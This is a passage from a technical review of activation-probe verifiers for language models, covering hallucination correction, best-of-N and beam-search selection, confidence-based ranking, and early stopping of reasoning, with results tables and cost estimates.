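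| System | Trained model | Effect on later text | Direct repair | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, inserted, 1 candidate | 0 | 25.9% | 5.4% | 31.3% |
| Trained, not inserted, 1 candidate | 10.0% | 0 | 21.3% | 31.3% |
| Trained, inserted, 1 candidate | 10.0% | 34.7% | 11.8% | 56.6% |
| Trained, inserted, 32 candidates | 10.0% | 35.4% | 12.5% | 58.0% |

Direct repair contributes less when the interventions are inserted, because fewer errors remain to repair. The monitor catches 5.4 false claims per answer instead of 9.6.

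The effect on later text is by far the largest, and it doesn't depend much on the quality of the interventions. When the untrained model's interventions are inserted, it repairs only 21% of the errors caught, yet later errors still fall by 26% of the original total. (A shorter account by Prasad and colleagues gives 24.9%.) The researchers suggest two explanations. A correction may prevent later claims that would have built on the error, or seeing earlier corrections may make the model more careful in general. In a small exploratory analysis of the trained model's answers, the activations for separate interventions resembled each other, which the researchers take as a sign of the second. Inserting the same passages at random places would be a good test of whether the effect requires the probe to find real errors.

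A model could also reduce its errors by making fewer claims. The number of claims per answer fell from 63.6 to 59.1, perhaps partly because the inserted passages use up some of the length limit. At the original error rate, that drop would remove only about 1.2 false claims per answer, but the actual reduction before any repairs was 8.0. Without insertions, the trained model made as many claims as the original. Gemini compared the two models' answers to 999 prompts and preferred the trained model's 50.9% of the time, so the 10-point improvement does not seem to have made the answers worse. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, except on MMLU, where they fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

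### Sampling after training

Best-of-32 raises the total reduction from 56.6% to 58.0%, a gain of only 1.4 points. The gain ranged from 0.6 to 2.2 points across the three seeds, which is small compared with the differences between seeds.

The effect on repairs is clearer when the interventions are not inserted, because the answers are then the same for both values of N.

| Model | Candidates | Fixed | Retracted | Total repaired |
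|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1 | 4.2% | 12.9% | 17.1% |
| Untrained | 32 | 11.4% | 19.3% | 30.7% |
| Trained | 1 | 16.5% | 35.7% | 52.2% |
| Trained | 32 | 22.9% | 32.4% | 55.3% |

Drawing 32 candidates adds 13.6 points before training and 3.1 points after it. The smaller gain after training is expected because training and selection use the same scores. Once the model usually writes interventions that the probes score highly, the best of 32 is not much better than the first. Training also helped more than selection, since one intervention from the trained model repairs more errors than the best of 256 from the untrained model.

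When selecting among 32 candidates, the trained model still fixes 6.4 percentage points more of the caught errors and retracts 3.4 points fewer. The total probably understates how much this matters to a reader who wants the right fact.

Prasad and colleagues tested many candidates with the untrained model only when the interventions were not inserted, so we do not know how far a developer could get by inserting the best of, say, 32 interventions without any training. For the trained model, better selection barely changed the effect on later text, which suggests that the total for this untested combination would not be far above 31%. If the better repairs simply added to the 26% effect on later text, the total would be in the mid-thirties.

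### The errors that remain

The full system leaves about 7.4 errors per answer, compared with 17.5 for the original model. Of those 7.4 errors, 4.2 are false claims that the monitor missed, 2.3 are false claims that it flagged but the interventions failed to repair, and 0.9 are true claims that the system wrongly corrected or retracted. Even if every intervention on a false claim succeeded, errors would be only 71% below the original model's level, so better monitoring could remove more errors than better selection.

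Of twenty interventions that Prasad and colleagues picked at random, four retract the wrong thing. In one, the model had attributed the Supreme Court case *Eisner v. Macomber* to an invented businessman, and the intervention retracted the case itself as nonexistent, although it is a well-known tax decision. Another of the twenty corrected something that was not an error. The model seems to have made up a sculptor to illustrate a point of contract law, and the intervention flagged the sculptor as unknown. A monitor trained only on factual claims can treat fiction as error in this way.

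Gemini labeled seven of the 20 interventions "fixed", but several of these only replace an invented detail with a general statement. In one, the model had cited a 1984 book by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant that does not exist. The intervention replaced this citation with a statement that Valiant published the work in a series of papers, and left out the 1984 paper the model should have cited. Goodfire has published a viewer that shows the individual flags and interventions in a selection of full answers.

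Inserting interventions sometimes ruins an answer. In about 3% of answers, a wrong intervention near the start contradicted the premise of the user's question, and the model then refused to continue properly or kept interrupting itself. In one answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model first corrected a false detail about the case. It later wrote that it had never heard of the case, then alternated between describing it and retracting the description. Prasad and colleagues expect that a more capable model trained on answers that contain interventions would solve this.

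The Goodfire researchers also did not test whether people like reading answers with insertions, because the preference test used answers without them. An average answer with insertions contains about six interruptions, and roughly one in seven of these concerns a true claim.

### One grader, one model and one set of prompts

Gemini supplied the labels for all four probes and graded the final results with much the same prompts. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of bad correction, the probes will learn to score it highly, best-of-N will select it, and Gemini will grade it as correct in the test. Training on the probes' scores could strengthen the same tendency. Some of the measured gain from extra samples may therefore reflect closer agreement with Gemini's grades rather than greater accuracy. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, repeating the web searches themselves,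 but they do not report how often they agreed with Gemini. Having people, or a model from another company, grade a sample of the chosen interventions would show how serious the problem is.

All the results also come from one mid-sized model and from LongFact++, on which about 28% of the original model's claims were false. Where errors are rarer, a larger share of the flags are wrong, and each wrong flag can lead the model to wrongly change a true claim.

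On the untrained model, the monitor caught 62% of false claims and flagged 2.6% of the other claims. If those rates held on other text, we estimate that choosing among 256 interventions would repair as many claims as it spoiled when about 11% of claims were false. Below that level, it would do more harm than good by the paper's measure. The break-even point would be about 13% with a single intervention, and about 5% for the trained model with 32 inserted candidates, not counting the effect on later text. A developer whose model makes fewer errors than Gemma would need a stricter threshold, which would catch fewer of those errors.

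## Choosing among sampled solutions to reasoning problems

Mathematics is a convenient test for selection by probe because a program can label each solution by checking its final answer. Several solutions can also reach the same answer, so majority vote is an alternative to a probe. The other main alternative is a process reward model, a language model trained to score each step of a solution from its text. Most of the experiments use GSM8K (school word problems), MATH or its 500-problem subset MATH-500 (competition problems), or AIME (a harder American competition with 30 problems a year).

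### Turning a solution into one score

A solution may have 1,000 tokens, each with a vector at every layer, and the probe has to reduce all these numbers to one.

SWIFT does this with linear formulas alone. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, join the vectors from all layers at token t into one long vector hₜ and compute

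gate gₜ = sigmoid(u·hₜ + c)

reward rₜ = w·hₜ + b

score = Σ(gₜ × rₜ) / Σgₜ

The gate determines how much a token's reward counts toward the score, which is a weighted average. If three tokens have rewards of 2, −1 and 1 and gates of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the score is 2.2/1.5, or 1.47. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe has about 270,000 weights. Guo and colleagues fit them with logistic loss, using only whether each solution's final answer was right. In their examples, the tokens that move the score most are numbers, mathematical symbols, words such as "answer", and the marker that ends the reply.

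*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) uses far fewer vectors, keeping only the last layer's activations at the end of each reasoning step, as marked by punctuation and line breaks. This leaves at most 100 vectors per solution. A linear layer reduces each vector to 256 numbers, a two-layer transformer combines information across the steps, and a linear formula turns the average across steps into a score. The network has about two million parameters.

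It learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem:

ranking loss = average over all right–wrong pairs of log(1 + e^−(s_right − s_wrong))

where s is a solution's score. If the right solution scores 2 and the wrong one 0, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If the scores are the other way round, it adds 2.13. Adding the same number to every score for a problem changes nothing, so the network gains nothing by recognising easy problems. It has to learn the ranking within each problem. On GSM8K solutions from Qwen3-1.7B, this loss gave a within-problem AUROC of 0.718 and a best-of-8 accuracy of 85.9%, compared with 0.687 and 83.9% for the usual logistic loss. On MATH-500, the difference in accuracy was too small to matter.

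ReProbe scores each step separately. Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *ReProbe*, pass the activations of all tokens in a step through a one-layer transformer, average the results and have a small network estimate the probability that the step is correct. Another version reads attention weights and output probabilities instead of activations. Both have fewer than ten million parameters. The training set contains about 32,000 solutions to mathematics problems. Either a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, or the model that wrote the solutions labelled every step, with the reference answer in view. (The paper puts the cost of these labels at about $200 in one place and at more than $2,000 in another.)

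Best-of-N needs one score per solution. A common choice is the lowest step score, because one wrong step can make the later steps wrong too. A solution whose steps score 0.95, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 would get 0.3.

*CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) ranks solutions without fitted weights. It subtracts the activations at the start of a model's reasoning from those at the end, averages these differences over 10,000 correct solutions, and prefers new solutions whose difference is close to that average. The paper calls the method training-free, though it needs labelled solutions just as the others do. On AIME 2024, a majority vote over 64 samples from a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 56.7%. Limiting the vote to the 16 samples that CLUE ranked highest raised the score to 70.0%, a gain of four problems out of 30.

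*Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski et al., 2025) scores solutions with boosted decision trees, a classifier that adds up the outputs of many small trees. The classifier uses activations from the last 16 tokens at five layers, because the signal was strongest at the end of the solution. But on MATH, even the first few tokens predicted correctness clearly better than chance. As in Bulut's experiment, the probe was probably detecting how hard the problem was.

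### How much the probes gain

SWIFT has the largest reported gains. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on MATH when different verifiers choose among its solutions.

| Verifier | 1 sample | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | 47.2% | 55.4% | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| Skywork reward model (8B) | 47.2% | 52.2% | 52.4% | 53.4% |
| Eurus reward model (7B), fine-tuned | 47.2% | 51.8% | 53.0% | 50.2% |

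The fine-tuned Eurus model is the fairer comparison for SWIFT, because Guo and colleagues trained it further on solutions from the same datasets. The other reward models lacked that training, while SWIFT learned from 6,000 problems per dataset, with eight solutions to each. Averaged over three generators and three values of N, SWIFT led the fine-tuned model by 6.4 points on MATH and 8 points on questions about code, but only 0.6 on GSM8K. The main results do not include majority vote, so we can't tell how much of the gain on MATH a developer could get without a verifier.

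Some of the text reward models got worse as N grew, which happens when a verifier gives its highest scores to wrong answers. The worst case was a 7B process reward model on a coin-flip tracking task, where accuracy fell from 62.4% with four samples to 15.2% with 64. SWIFT's accuracy did not collapse this way, perhaps because it was trained on the same generator and the same kind of problem.

Li and Zhu tested HSRM on four sizes of Qwen3 and four benchmarks, choosing among eight solutions to each problem. In 15 of the 16 combinations, it did at least as well as a text verifier with 55 million parameters. In the most quoted comparison, on GSM8K with Qwen3-1.7B, a version that reads the top four layers reached 86.9%, while a text-only verifier of similar size reached 82.2%. The text-only verifier had to learn to interpret text from a few hundred problems, and its within-problem AUROC was 0.519,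 so it was choosing almost at random. The experiment shows that activations are a much better input than text for a very small network. A verifier that can already interpret mathematical text is harder to beat. A 7B process reward model roughly matched HSRM on GSM8K and stayed ahead on the harder benchmarks, especially AIME.

Simple scores that need no training also came close to HSRM. Li and Zhu tried the probability of the text, several measures of uncertainty, and the length of the solution, then compared HSRM with the best of these in each combination. HSRM won 12 of the 16 comparisons, tied two and lost two, with an average lead of 0.6 points. This is a hard test for HSRM, because nobody knows in advance which simple score will be best. In three combinations, the best simple method was to pick the shortest solution, which is worth trying before collecting any labels.

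A probe's success may come from surface features such as the answer's length. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe chose among four answers to each of 39 questions that had both right and wrong candidates. It picked a right answer 34 times, where random choice would average 23. A selector that used only the answer's length, whether it had a final-answer line and whether it had hit the token limit was right 35 times. Some candidates never reached a usable answer, which made these surface features unusually informative. On a second set of 32 questions, the probe was right 27 times and the surface selector 24, too small a difference to establish which is better. SWIFT may use similar clues, since it attends to the word "answer" and the end-of-reply marker.

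Selection accuracy is often well below coverage. Given eight solutions from Llama-3.1-8B to each MATH-500 problem, HSRM picked a correct one for 56.8% of problems, while coverage was 87.1%. On about three problems in ten, HSRM picked a wrong solution even though at least one of the eight was correct. The 55-million-parameter text verifier did worse, at 52.3%.

HSRM gained only 0 to 1.2 points on GSM8K and MATH-500 when the Qwen3 models sampled 64 solutions instead of eight. Li and Zhu suggest that many of these sets of solutions were already close to their coverage limit. That is plausible for the largest model on GSM8K, at about 96%, but less so for the smallest on MATH-500, which stayed near 76%. A verifier that had reached the limit of its own precision would also gain little from more solutions.

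### Reading the answer instead of the thinking

Many current models write a long passage of reasoning, often called thinking, before the answer that the user sees. A probe could read both the reasoning and the answer, or only the answer. Li and Zhu compared both options on MATH-500.

| Generator | HSRM reads | Within-problem AUROC | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Thinking and answer | 0.669 | 82.0% |
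| Qwen3-1.7B | Answer only | 0.736 | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Thinking and answer | 0.672 | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Answer only | 0.884 | 87.0% |

Their explanation is that a model often tries a wrong idea while thinking and then drops it. The activations at that moment may correctly reflect an error that no longer matters by the end. HSRM probably adds to the problem by averaging over all the steps, so the few vectors from the answer have little effect on the average compared with the dozens from the thinking.

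Accuracy changed much less than AUROC. For Qwen3-4B, the gain of 0.7 points is smaller than the variation between training runs. When the model is right nearly 90% of the time, probably few problems have both right and wrong solutions to choose between. A better ranking should matter more on harder problems, which Li and Zhu did not test.

### Scoring steps: ReProbe in best-of-N

Ni and colleagues used ReProbe to choose among solutions sampled from Qwen3-8B on eight datasets covering mathematics, planning, science and general knowledge. They sampled ten solutions per problem, or five for the planning tasks.

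| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one sample | 59.8% |
| Best process reward models | 61.5% |
| ReProbe, four versions | 61.9% to 62.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, one sample | 67.3% |
| Coverage for Qwen3-8B | 72.1% |

The best version gained three of a possible 12.3 points, or about a quarter. On average, a single sample from the 14B model scored well above the 8B model with ReProbe, mostly because of the planning tasks, though the paper emphasises the several datasets where the 8B model with ReProbe did better.

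Majority voting was possible on three datasets. On GSM8K it scored 97.6%, and the best version of ReProbe scored 97.8%. On the other two, voting scored slightly below a single sample, with 92.5% on science questions and 86.6% on general knowledge, while the best versions of ReProbe scored 97.1% and 88.6%. The probe therefore seems most useful where voting is no better than taking a single sample.

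The result was weaker in thinking mode. With ten samples from Qwen3-1.7B on five datasets, ReProbe raised accuracy from 52.8% to 60.6%. Choosing the solution the model gave the highest probability also reached 60.6%, without labels or training. Two process reward models did better, at 62.0% and 63.0%. Coverage was 83.4%.

Yet on this model, ReProbe was slightly better than every process reward model at finding wrong steps. Long thinking may explain the contradiction. If a solution's score is its lowest step score, one wrong idea that the model later abandoned can give a low score to a solution with a correct answer, even if the probe judged that step accurately. Reading only the answer, as HSRM can, would avoid this problem.

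### Scoring steps: beam search

Step scores also let a system choose among unfinished solutions. In beam search, the system keeps the B best partial solutions, has the model write N possible next steps for each, scores all B × N extended solutions, and keeps the best B. It repeats this until the solutions are complete.

Suppose the system keeps B = 2 partial solutions and samples N = 3 next steps for each. The next steps for partial solution A score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and those for partial solution C score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. The system keeps the two best, which both continue A, and drops C. This saves the computing that best-of-N would spend on finishing C, but a mistaken score early on can remove the only partial solution that would have led to the right answer.

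Ni and colleagues used B = 5 and N = 5, so the verifier compares 25 candidates at every step. Their average accuracy is 76.6% for beam search with the best version of ReProbe and 62.8% for best-of-N. These averages aren't directly comparable, because the beam-search average leaves out a meeting-planning task on which best-of-N accuracy was never above 7%. The next table gives the averages for both methods on the seven datasets they share, where a single sample scores 67.6%.

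| Verifier | Best-of-N | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| ReProbe on activations, DeepSeek-R1 labels | 69.9% | 76.6% |
| ReProbe on activations, the model's own labels | 70.3% | 73.2% |
| ReProbe on attention and probabilities, DeepSeek-R1 labels | 70.8% | 70.0% |
| ReProbe on attention and probabilities, the model's own labels | 70.2% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 68.8% | 71.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 69.5% | 70.7% |

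On equal terms, the best beam-search result is about six points above the best best-of-N result, not 14. Beam search also generates 25 candidates for each step, while best-of-N generates five or ten complete solutions, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. A comparison with best-of-25 would show whether it does.

The gains also vary widely across datasets. For the version with the highest average, nearly all the improvement over best-of-N came from two datasets, undergraduate proofs (from 74.1% to 95.6%) and calendar scheduling (from 26.0% to 48.0%). On MATH, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 86.8%, well below the accuracy of a single sample. DeepSeek-R1 both graded the proofs and labelled the steps this version was trained on, so part of the gain on proofs could reflect DeepSeek-R1's particular standards. The version trained on the model's own labels also improved on proofs,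 but by less, from 78.5% to 90.6%.

### Do the probes work on new kinds of problem?

Orgad and colleagues found that probes for factual errors often failed on a new dataset. Probes for reasoning seem to transfer better. Li and Zhu trained HSRM only on GSM8K or only on MATH-500 and tested it on the much harder OlympiadBench. It beat the 55-million-parameter text verifier for all four sizes of Qwen3 and came close to the 7B process reward model. Both verifiers were still far below coverage, so a better selector could improve results there considerably.

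Ni and colleagues tested whether verifiers trained on mathematics also work on other tasks. They scored each verifier's detection of wrong steps by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and about equal to the share of wrong steps for a random one. On mathematics, the best process reward model scored 0.514 and the best version of ReProbe 0.498. On planning and general questions, ReProbe scored 0.667 and the best process reward model 0.595, although both were trained only on mathematics. The test on general questions was not fully independent, because Ni and colleagues used some examples from those datasets to choose which version of the probe to keep. They did not use the planning tasks this way, and ReProbe's lead there was just as clear.

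A likely reason is that a process reward model judges the content of a step, which requires knowledge of the subject, while the probe can detect signs of the generator's uncertainty, which may look similar in a proof and a travel plan. Training on varied problems also helps. ReProbe's average score was 0.507 when it was trained on 2,000 problems chosen to be as different as possible, compared with 0.461 for 2,000 similar ones.

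Combining the two kinds of verifier helps somewhat, as expected if they use different evidence. A simple formula combining ReProbe's score with a process reward model's score found more wrong steps on MATH (0.613) than the reward model (0.586) or the probe (0.529) alone. Guo and colleagues also selected better solutions on GSM8K by combining SWIFT with text reward models, but not on MATH, where SWIFT was already far ahead of the reward models.

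Each generator needs its own probe, because activations differ between models in meaning and often in length, whereas a process reward model can read text from any source. A separate observer model could read the solutions and supply the activations, but running it would use most of the compute that probes save. A new probe needs little training data. HSRM chose a correct solution 83.4% of the time when trained on solutions to 25 GSM8K problems, and 86.2% of the time when trained on solutions to 500.

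### Selecting by confidence, without labels

*Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (Kong, Hui and colleagues, 2026) shows that choosing the solution in which the model was most confident can do worse than taking one sample at random. This method needs no labels, but it depends on the model's own probabilities indicating which solutions are right.

They measure confidence at each token as

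confidence = −(average log probability of the five likeliest tokens)

Confidence is high when the model strongly favours one token, because the other four then have tiny probabilities. If the top token has probability 0.96 and the other four have 0.01 each, confidence is 3.7. If all five have probability 0.2, it is 1.6.

On programming problems that GPT-OSS-120B solved less than 20% of the time, its wrong solutions had a higher average confidence than its right ones, and the most confident solutions of all were especially likely to be wrong. Kong and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes commits to one approach too early. Their score therefore rewards confidence at the end and penalises it at the start:

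score = final confidence − 3 × initial confidence

Each confidence is averaged over a fifth of the reasoning, after the first 5% is skipped. The table gives each method's accuracy when choosing among 64 samples.

| Method | GPT-OSS-120B, programming | GPT-OSS-20B, competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 65.7% | 76.5% |
| Highest average confidence | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| Highest confidence in the last fifth | 61.9% | 69.3% |
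| Consilience score | 69.7% | 78.0% |

The gains are modest for a method that uses 64 samples, but majority vote cannot be used on the programming problems. Nearly all the improvement over average confidence was on medium and hard problems. On the hardest ones, the new score's AUROC was 0.61 to 0.62, while average confidence did no better than chance. The correction was unnecessary for a smaller model based on DeepSeek-R1, where average confidence raised accuracy on the programming problems from 47.8% to 54.9% and the new score raised it to 54.0%.

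For GPT-OSS-120B, the Consilience score worked much better when it was computed from the thinking alone than when the final answer was included (69.7% instead of 62.2%). Li and Zhu found the opposite for HSRM, but the two results are compatible. Once a model has reached a conclusion, it can write it up with high probability whether or not the conclusion is right, so the probabilities in the answer are weak evidence of correctness. The activations at the same tokens can still contain information about how the model reached the conclusion.

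Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, take a different view of the end of the text. They compute the token entropy over a final stretch of each sample, whose length depends on the length and entropy of the whole set, and choose the sample with the lowest median. For Qwen3-4B with 32 samples, the averages over seven benchmarks were:

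| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One sample | 38.8% |
| Lowest entropy near the end | 44.1% |
| Majority vote | 46.0% |
| Coverage | 66.8% |

Voting beat the entropy score by 5 to 12 points on three years of AIME, but trailed it by 3 to 5 points on the other four benchmarks, which were two editions of another mathematics competition, a graduate-level science benchmark and a programming benchmark. On that other competition, voting barely improved on a single sample, which suggests that the model's most common answer was often wrong.

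The entropy score can also help on tasks where voting is impossible. When a fine-tuned model drew computer-aided designs from images, selecting samples by entropy raised the average overlap with the target shape from 0.41 to 0.45, although the best of 128 samples averaged 0.83. On difficult medical questions, selecting by entropy lowered the answers' score by 1.5%. Doctors' criteria for a good answer to these questions cover many separate points, and a model can have high confidence in an answer that omits several of them.

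Kong and colleagues found that high confidence near the end of a solution was a poor basis for selection with GPT-OSS-120B, while Giannone and colleagues found low entropy near the end useful with Qwen3-4B. The models, tasks and exact formulas all differ, so neither result can be assumed to hold for a new model. A small labelled set is enough to check which score works, and a developer who has one could also use it to fit a probe. The main advantage of confidence scores is that they need only token probabilities, which some companies provide for models whose activations they keep private. SWIFT can also run on such data. Using only the model's raw output scores, it reached 55.8% on MATH with 64 samples from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 62.6% using activations.

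### Reading all the candidates together

The verifiers described so far score one solution at a time, and majority vote uses only the agreement among final answers. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of information in a verifier that reads the last-layer activations for the final answers of all N solutions at once. For each answer, a single transformer layer combines information from the whole set, from matching answers, and from the answer's own tokens, in proportions learned during training. The verifier also receives the share of solutions that agree with each answer, and it averages its scores over matching answers.

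Given 64 solutions per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, this joint verifier chose a correct answer for 58.7% of problems from the AMC 12, another American competition. The best alternative, a 7B process reward model, reached 55.2%. As a control, Kim and colleagues trained the same network to judge one solution at a time. It was no more accurate than an ordinary probe, so the improvement must come from comparing solutions and not from the larger network. The advantage is clear only with about 16 or more solutions, and all the tests were in mathematics.

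Weighting each vote by the probe's score did not help consistently, and the same method made the process reward model perform worse on every dataset. In one problem, only one of the 16 solutions was right. The ordinary probe gave it the highest score, but the weighted vote did not select it because no other solution reached the same answer. A trained combination can learn when to select an answer that only one solution supports.

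The verifier also depends less than the probe with weighted voting on recognising which answers match. Kim and colleagues replaced the program's judgements of whether two answers match with coin tosses, and retrained the verifier. Its accuracy on a set of olympiad problems fell only from 34.8% to 33.6%, while that of the probe with weighted voting fell from 32.1% to 24.6%. The activations seem to show well enough which solutions agree. That would be useful for tasks such as long written answers, where no program can decide whether two answers are the same, but nobody has tested the verifier on such tasks.

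A language model can also read all the solutions and choose the best. Kim and colleagues report that one such method takes about 130 seconds for 16 solutions, compared with 0.006 seconds for theirs.

### What the saved computing is worth

Probes are often promoted for their small size. HSRM has about 3,500 times fewer parameters than the 7B process reward model and needs about 100,000 times less compute to score a solution. The overall saving is smaller, because the system still has to generate every solution before it can score any.

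Suppose the generator has eight billion parameters and writes solutions of 1,000 tokens. Producing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a solution costs

2 × 8 billion × 1,000 = 16 trillion operations

A text verifier of the same size that reads every token needs about 16 trillion more. A probe such as HSRM needs less than a billion, which we can ignore. With a budget of 256 trillion operations, the developer can have:

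| Verifier | Cost per solution | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Text verifier as large as the generator | 32 trillion | 8 |
| Probe | 16 trillion | 16 |

The probe therefore doubles the number of samples. Making it ten times smaller would add almost nothing, since generation already takes nearly the whole budget. In general, the probe multiplies the number of samples by

1 + (verifier's parameters / generator's parameters)

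The factor is about 5.5, or two and a half doublings, for a 1.7B generator with a 7.6B process reward model. It falls to 1.11 for a 70B generator with the same reward model.

The gain from doubling the number of sampled solutions depends on the probe. For HSRM, going from eight to 16 solutions raised accuracy by an average of 0.3 points across the eight model-dataset combinations Li and Zhu tested. For SWIFT on MATH with Llama-3.1-8B, each doubling between four and 64 samples added nearly two points. A text verifier of the generator's size is worth the extra compute if it improves on the probe's accuracy by more than doubling the samples would. This may well be true for HSRM on AIME, where the 7B process reward model kept a clear lead.

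The comparison changes when it is measured in seconds instead of operations. A generator has to write its tokens one after another, but a verifier that only reads can process them all at once, which is much faster for the same number of operations. In tests by Ni and colleagues, scoring 500 MATH solutions took 13 seconds with ReProbe and 34 with the fastest 7B process reward model, so the probe was about 2.6 times as fast. The probe would save much more time compared with a verifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, because that verifier also has to generate its tokens one after another.

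A count of operations leaves out some of the time and memory that probes need. Piotrowski and colleagues warn that extracting activations can slow generation considerably. Storage can also be a problem, since saving every layer's vector for every token of 64 solutions from Llama-3.1-8B would take about 17 gigabytes at two bytes per number. SWIFT can avoid this by computing each token's gate and reward as soon as the model writes it, then discarding the vectors. HSRM needs to store less than one megabyte per solution.

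## Using the probe to stop, resample or call a stronger checker

Best-of-N draws as many samples for an easy question as for a hard one. A probe's score can help allocate compute more selectively. The software can stop the model's reasoning once the current answer scores high enough, draw another sample only while the best one so far scores low, or send only doubtful cases to a checker that uses more compute.

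### Why a threshold needs more than the right order

Best-of-N only compares scores with each other, while a rule with a fixed threshold also depends on how high the scores are. Suppose the model gives three answers to a question, one after another, and two probes score them.

| Answer | Share of such answers that are right | Calibrated probe | Overconfident probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0.50 | 0.92 |
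| Second | 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Third | 40% | 0.40 | 0.88 |

Both probes rank the answers in the same order, so best-of-3 returns the second answer with either one. But if the software accepts the first answer that scores at least 0.9, it stops at the first answer with the overconfident probe, and that answer is right only half the time. With the calibrated probe, the software rejects all three and continues. If the software instead sends every answer that scores between 0.2 and 0.8 to a stronger checker, it sends all three with the calibrated probe and none with the overconfident one.

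A probe can still rank answers well on a new task but lose its calibration. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's intermediate answers were right. On AIME problems, a probe trained on logic puzzles had an AUROC of 0.81, about the same as the 0.80 of a probe trained on AIME itself. But its scores differed from the actual accuracy by 0.31 on average, compared with 0.10 for the AIME probe. A probe trained on MATH was off by 0.28 on AIME. Its scores were probably too high, because about 77% of the model's intermediate answers were right on MATH and only 35% on AIME.

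The score is usable even if it isn't a true probability, as long as labelled examples of the same task show how often answers above the threshold are right. With some verifiers, even that accuracy is hard to estimate. HSRM's ranking loss, for example, compares scores only within a problem, so a score of 2 need not mean the same thing on two different problems.

### Stopping the reasoning early

The stopping rule is:

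1. The model reasons until it reaches an answer.
2. The probe estimates the chance that this answer is right.
3. If the score is at or above the threshold, the software ends the reasoning and returns the answer.
4. Otherwise, the model continues to its next answer, and the software goes back to step 2.

Stopping early can save computing because reasoning models often reach the right answer and then keep checking it. Zhang and colleagues divided the reasoning at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which tend to start a new attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash found the answer in each piece and marked it right or wrong. The probe is a small network that reads the last layer's activations at the final token of each piece, though in many cases a linear formula worked just as well. HSRM ranked finished solutions better when it ignored the thinking, but a stopping rule can use only the thinking. Scoring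 only the latest answer at least avoids separately scoring ideas the model has already dropped.

On MATH-500, the model was right 88.6% of the time when it reasoned to the end. Stopping at a threshold of 0.9 saved 19% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. A threshold of 0.85 saved 24%, and accuracy fell to 88.2%, a difference of about two problems. At a threshold of 0.8, accuracy was 87.4%, while stopping after a fixed number of answers reached about 82.5% for a similar number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues applied the rule to completed reasoning in which Gemini had already located the answers. A working system would also have to recognise each answer as the model writes it.

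*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study from Goodfire and Harvard, used a different kind of probe on two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. This attention probe reads all the activations so far and predicts which of four options the model will eventually choose. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, its predictions were correct 88% of the time, averaged over all points in the reasoning. A linear probe that read one token was correct 32% of the time, barely better than chance. When the attention probe is confident enough, the software returns the probe's prediction directly.

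For DeepSeek-R1, a threshold of 0.95 on MMLU saved 68% of the tokens, and a threshold of 0.8 on GPQA saved 50%. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy. The paper's abstract gives different savings, up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with "similar accuracy". If a model that was right 90% of the time kept 97% of its accuracy, it would drop to about 87% and make roughly a quarter more errors. A developer would also have to choose the threshold before seeing the results, and the best threshold was different for the two tests.

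Early stopping is safest on questions that mostly require recall. On 215 of 522 MMLU questions, the probe was at least 90% confident from the first step of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to the last. On GPQA, its predictions started much worse and improved gradually, so stopping early is more likely to cut off useful work. Early stopping can also fail on a question that looks easy. When asked what a line of Python 3 code would print, DeepSeek-R1 first worked out the answer for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to about 90%. At step 38, the model corrected for the difference between the versions and changed its answer. A 90% threshold would probably have stopped it before then. The probe for GPT-OSS was also overconfident on GPQA, perhaps because Boppana and colleagues had trained it only on MMLU.

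The saved tokens could be used to generate more samples. With the same token budget, a saving of 24% allows about 32% more samples, and a saving of 68% allows about three times as many. Neither study tested whether choosing among these shortened samples works as well as choosing among complete ones.

### Setting a limit on early-stopping errors

*Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) chooses the threshold with a statistical test. One of its probes estimates whether the model's current answer matches the one it would give after reasoning to the end, so stopping early counts as an error only if it changes the answer.

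Suppose a developer will accept an error rate of 10% and has 450 calibration questions with complete reasoning. The test starts with the strictest threshold and works down. At a threshold of 0.9, early stopping changes 30 of the 450 answers. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of seeing so few changes would be only about 1%, so the threshold passes. At 0.8, it changes 40 answers. That would happen about a quarter of the time with a true error rate of 10%, which is too often to rule out, so the developer keeps 0.9. (Wu and colleagues actually measure the average gap between the probe's score and the outcome. This is close to the error rate when the scores at the stopping point are near 1.)

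The method guarantees that the error rate on new questions will probably stay below the limit, but only if those questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. On 50 test questions from the same source, the method cut thinking tokens by up to 60% without lowering accuracy. On three other benchmarks, it cut them by at most 20%, and on MATH-500 it did no better than a fixed token limit. The probe for unchanged answers still generally stayed within its error limits on these benchmarks.

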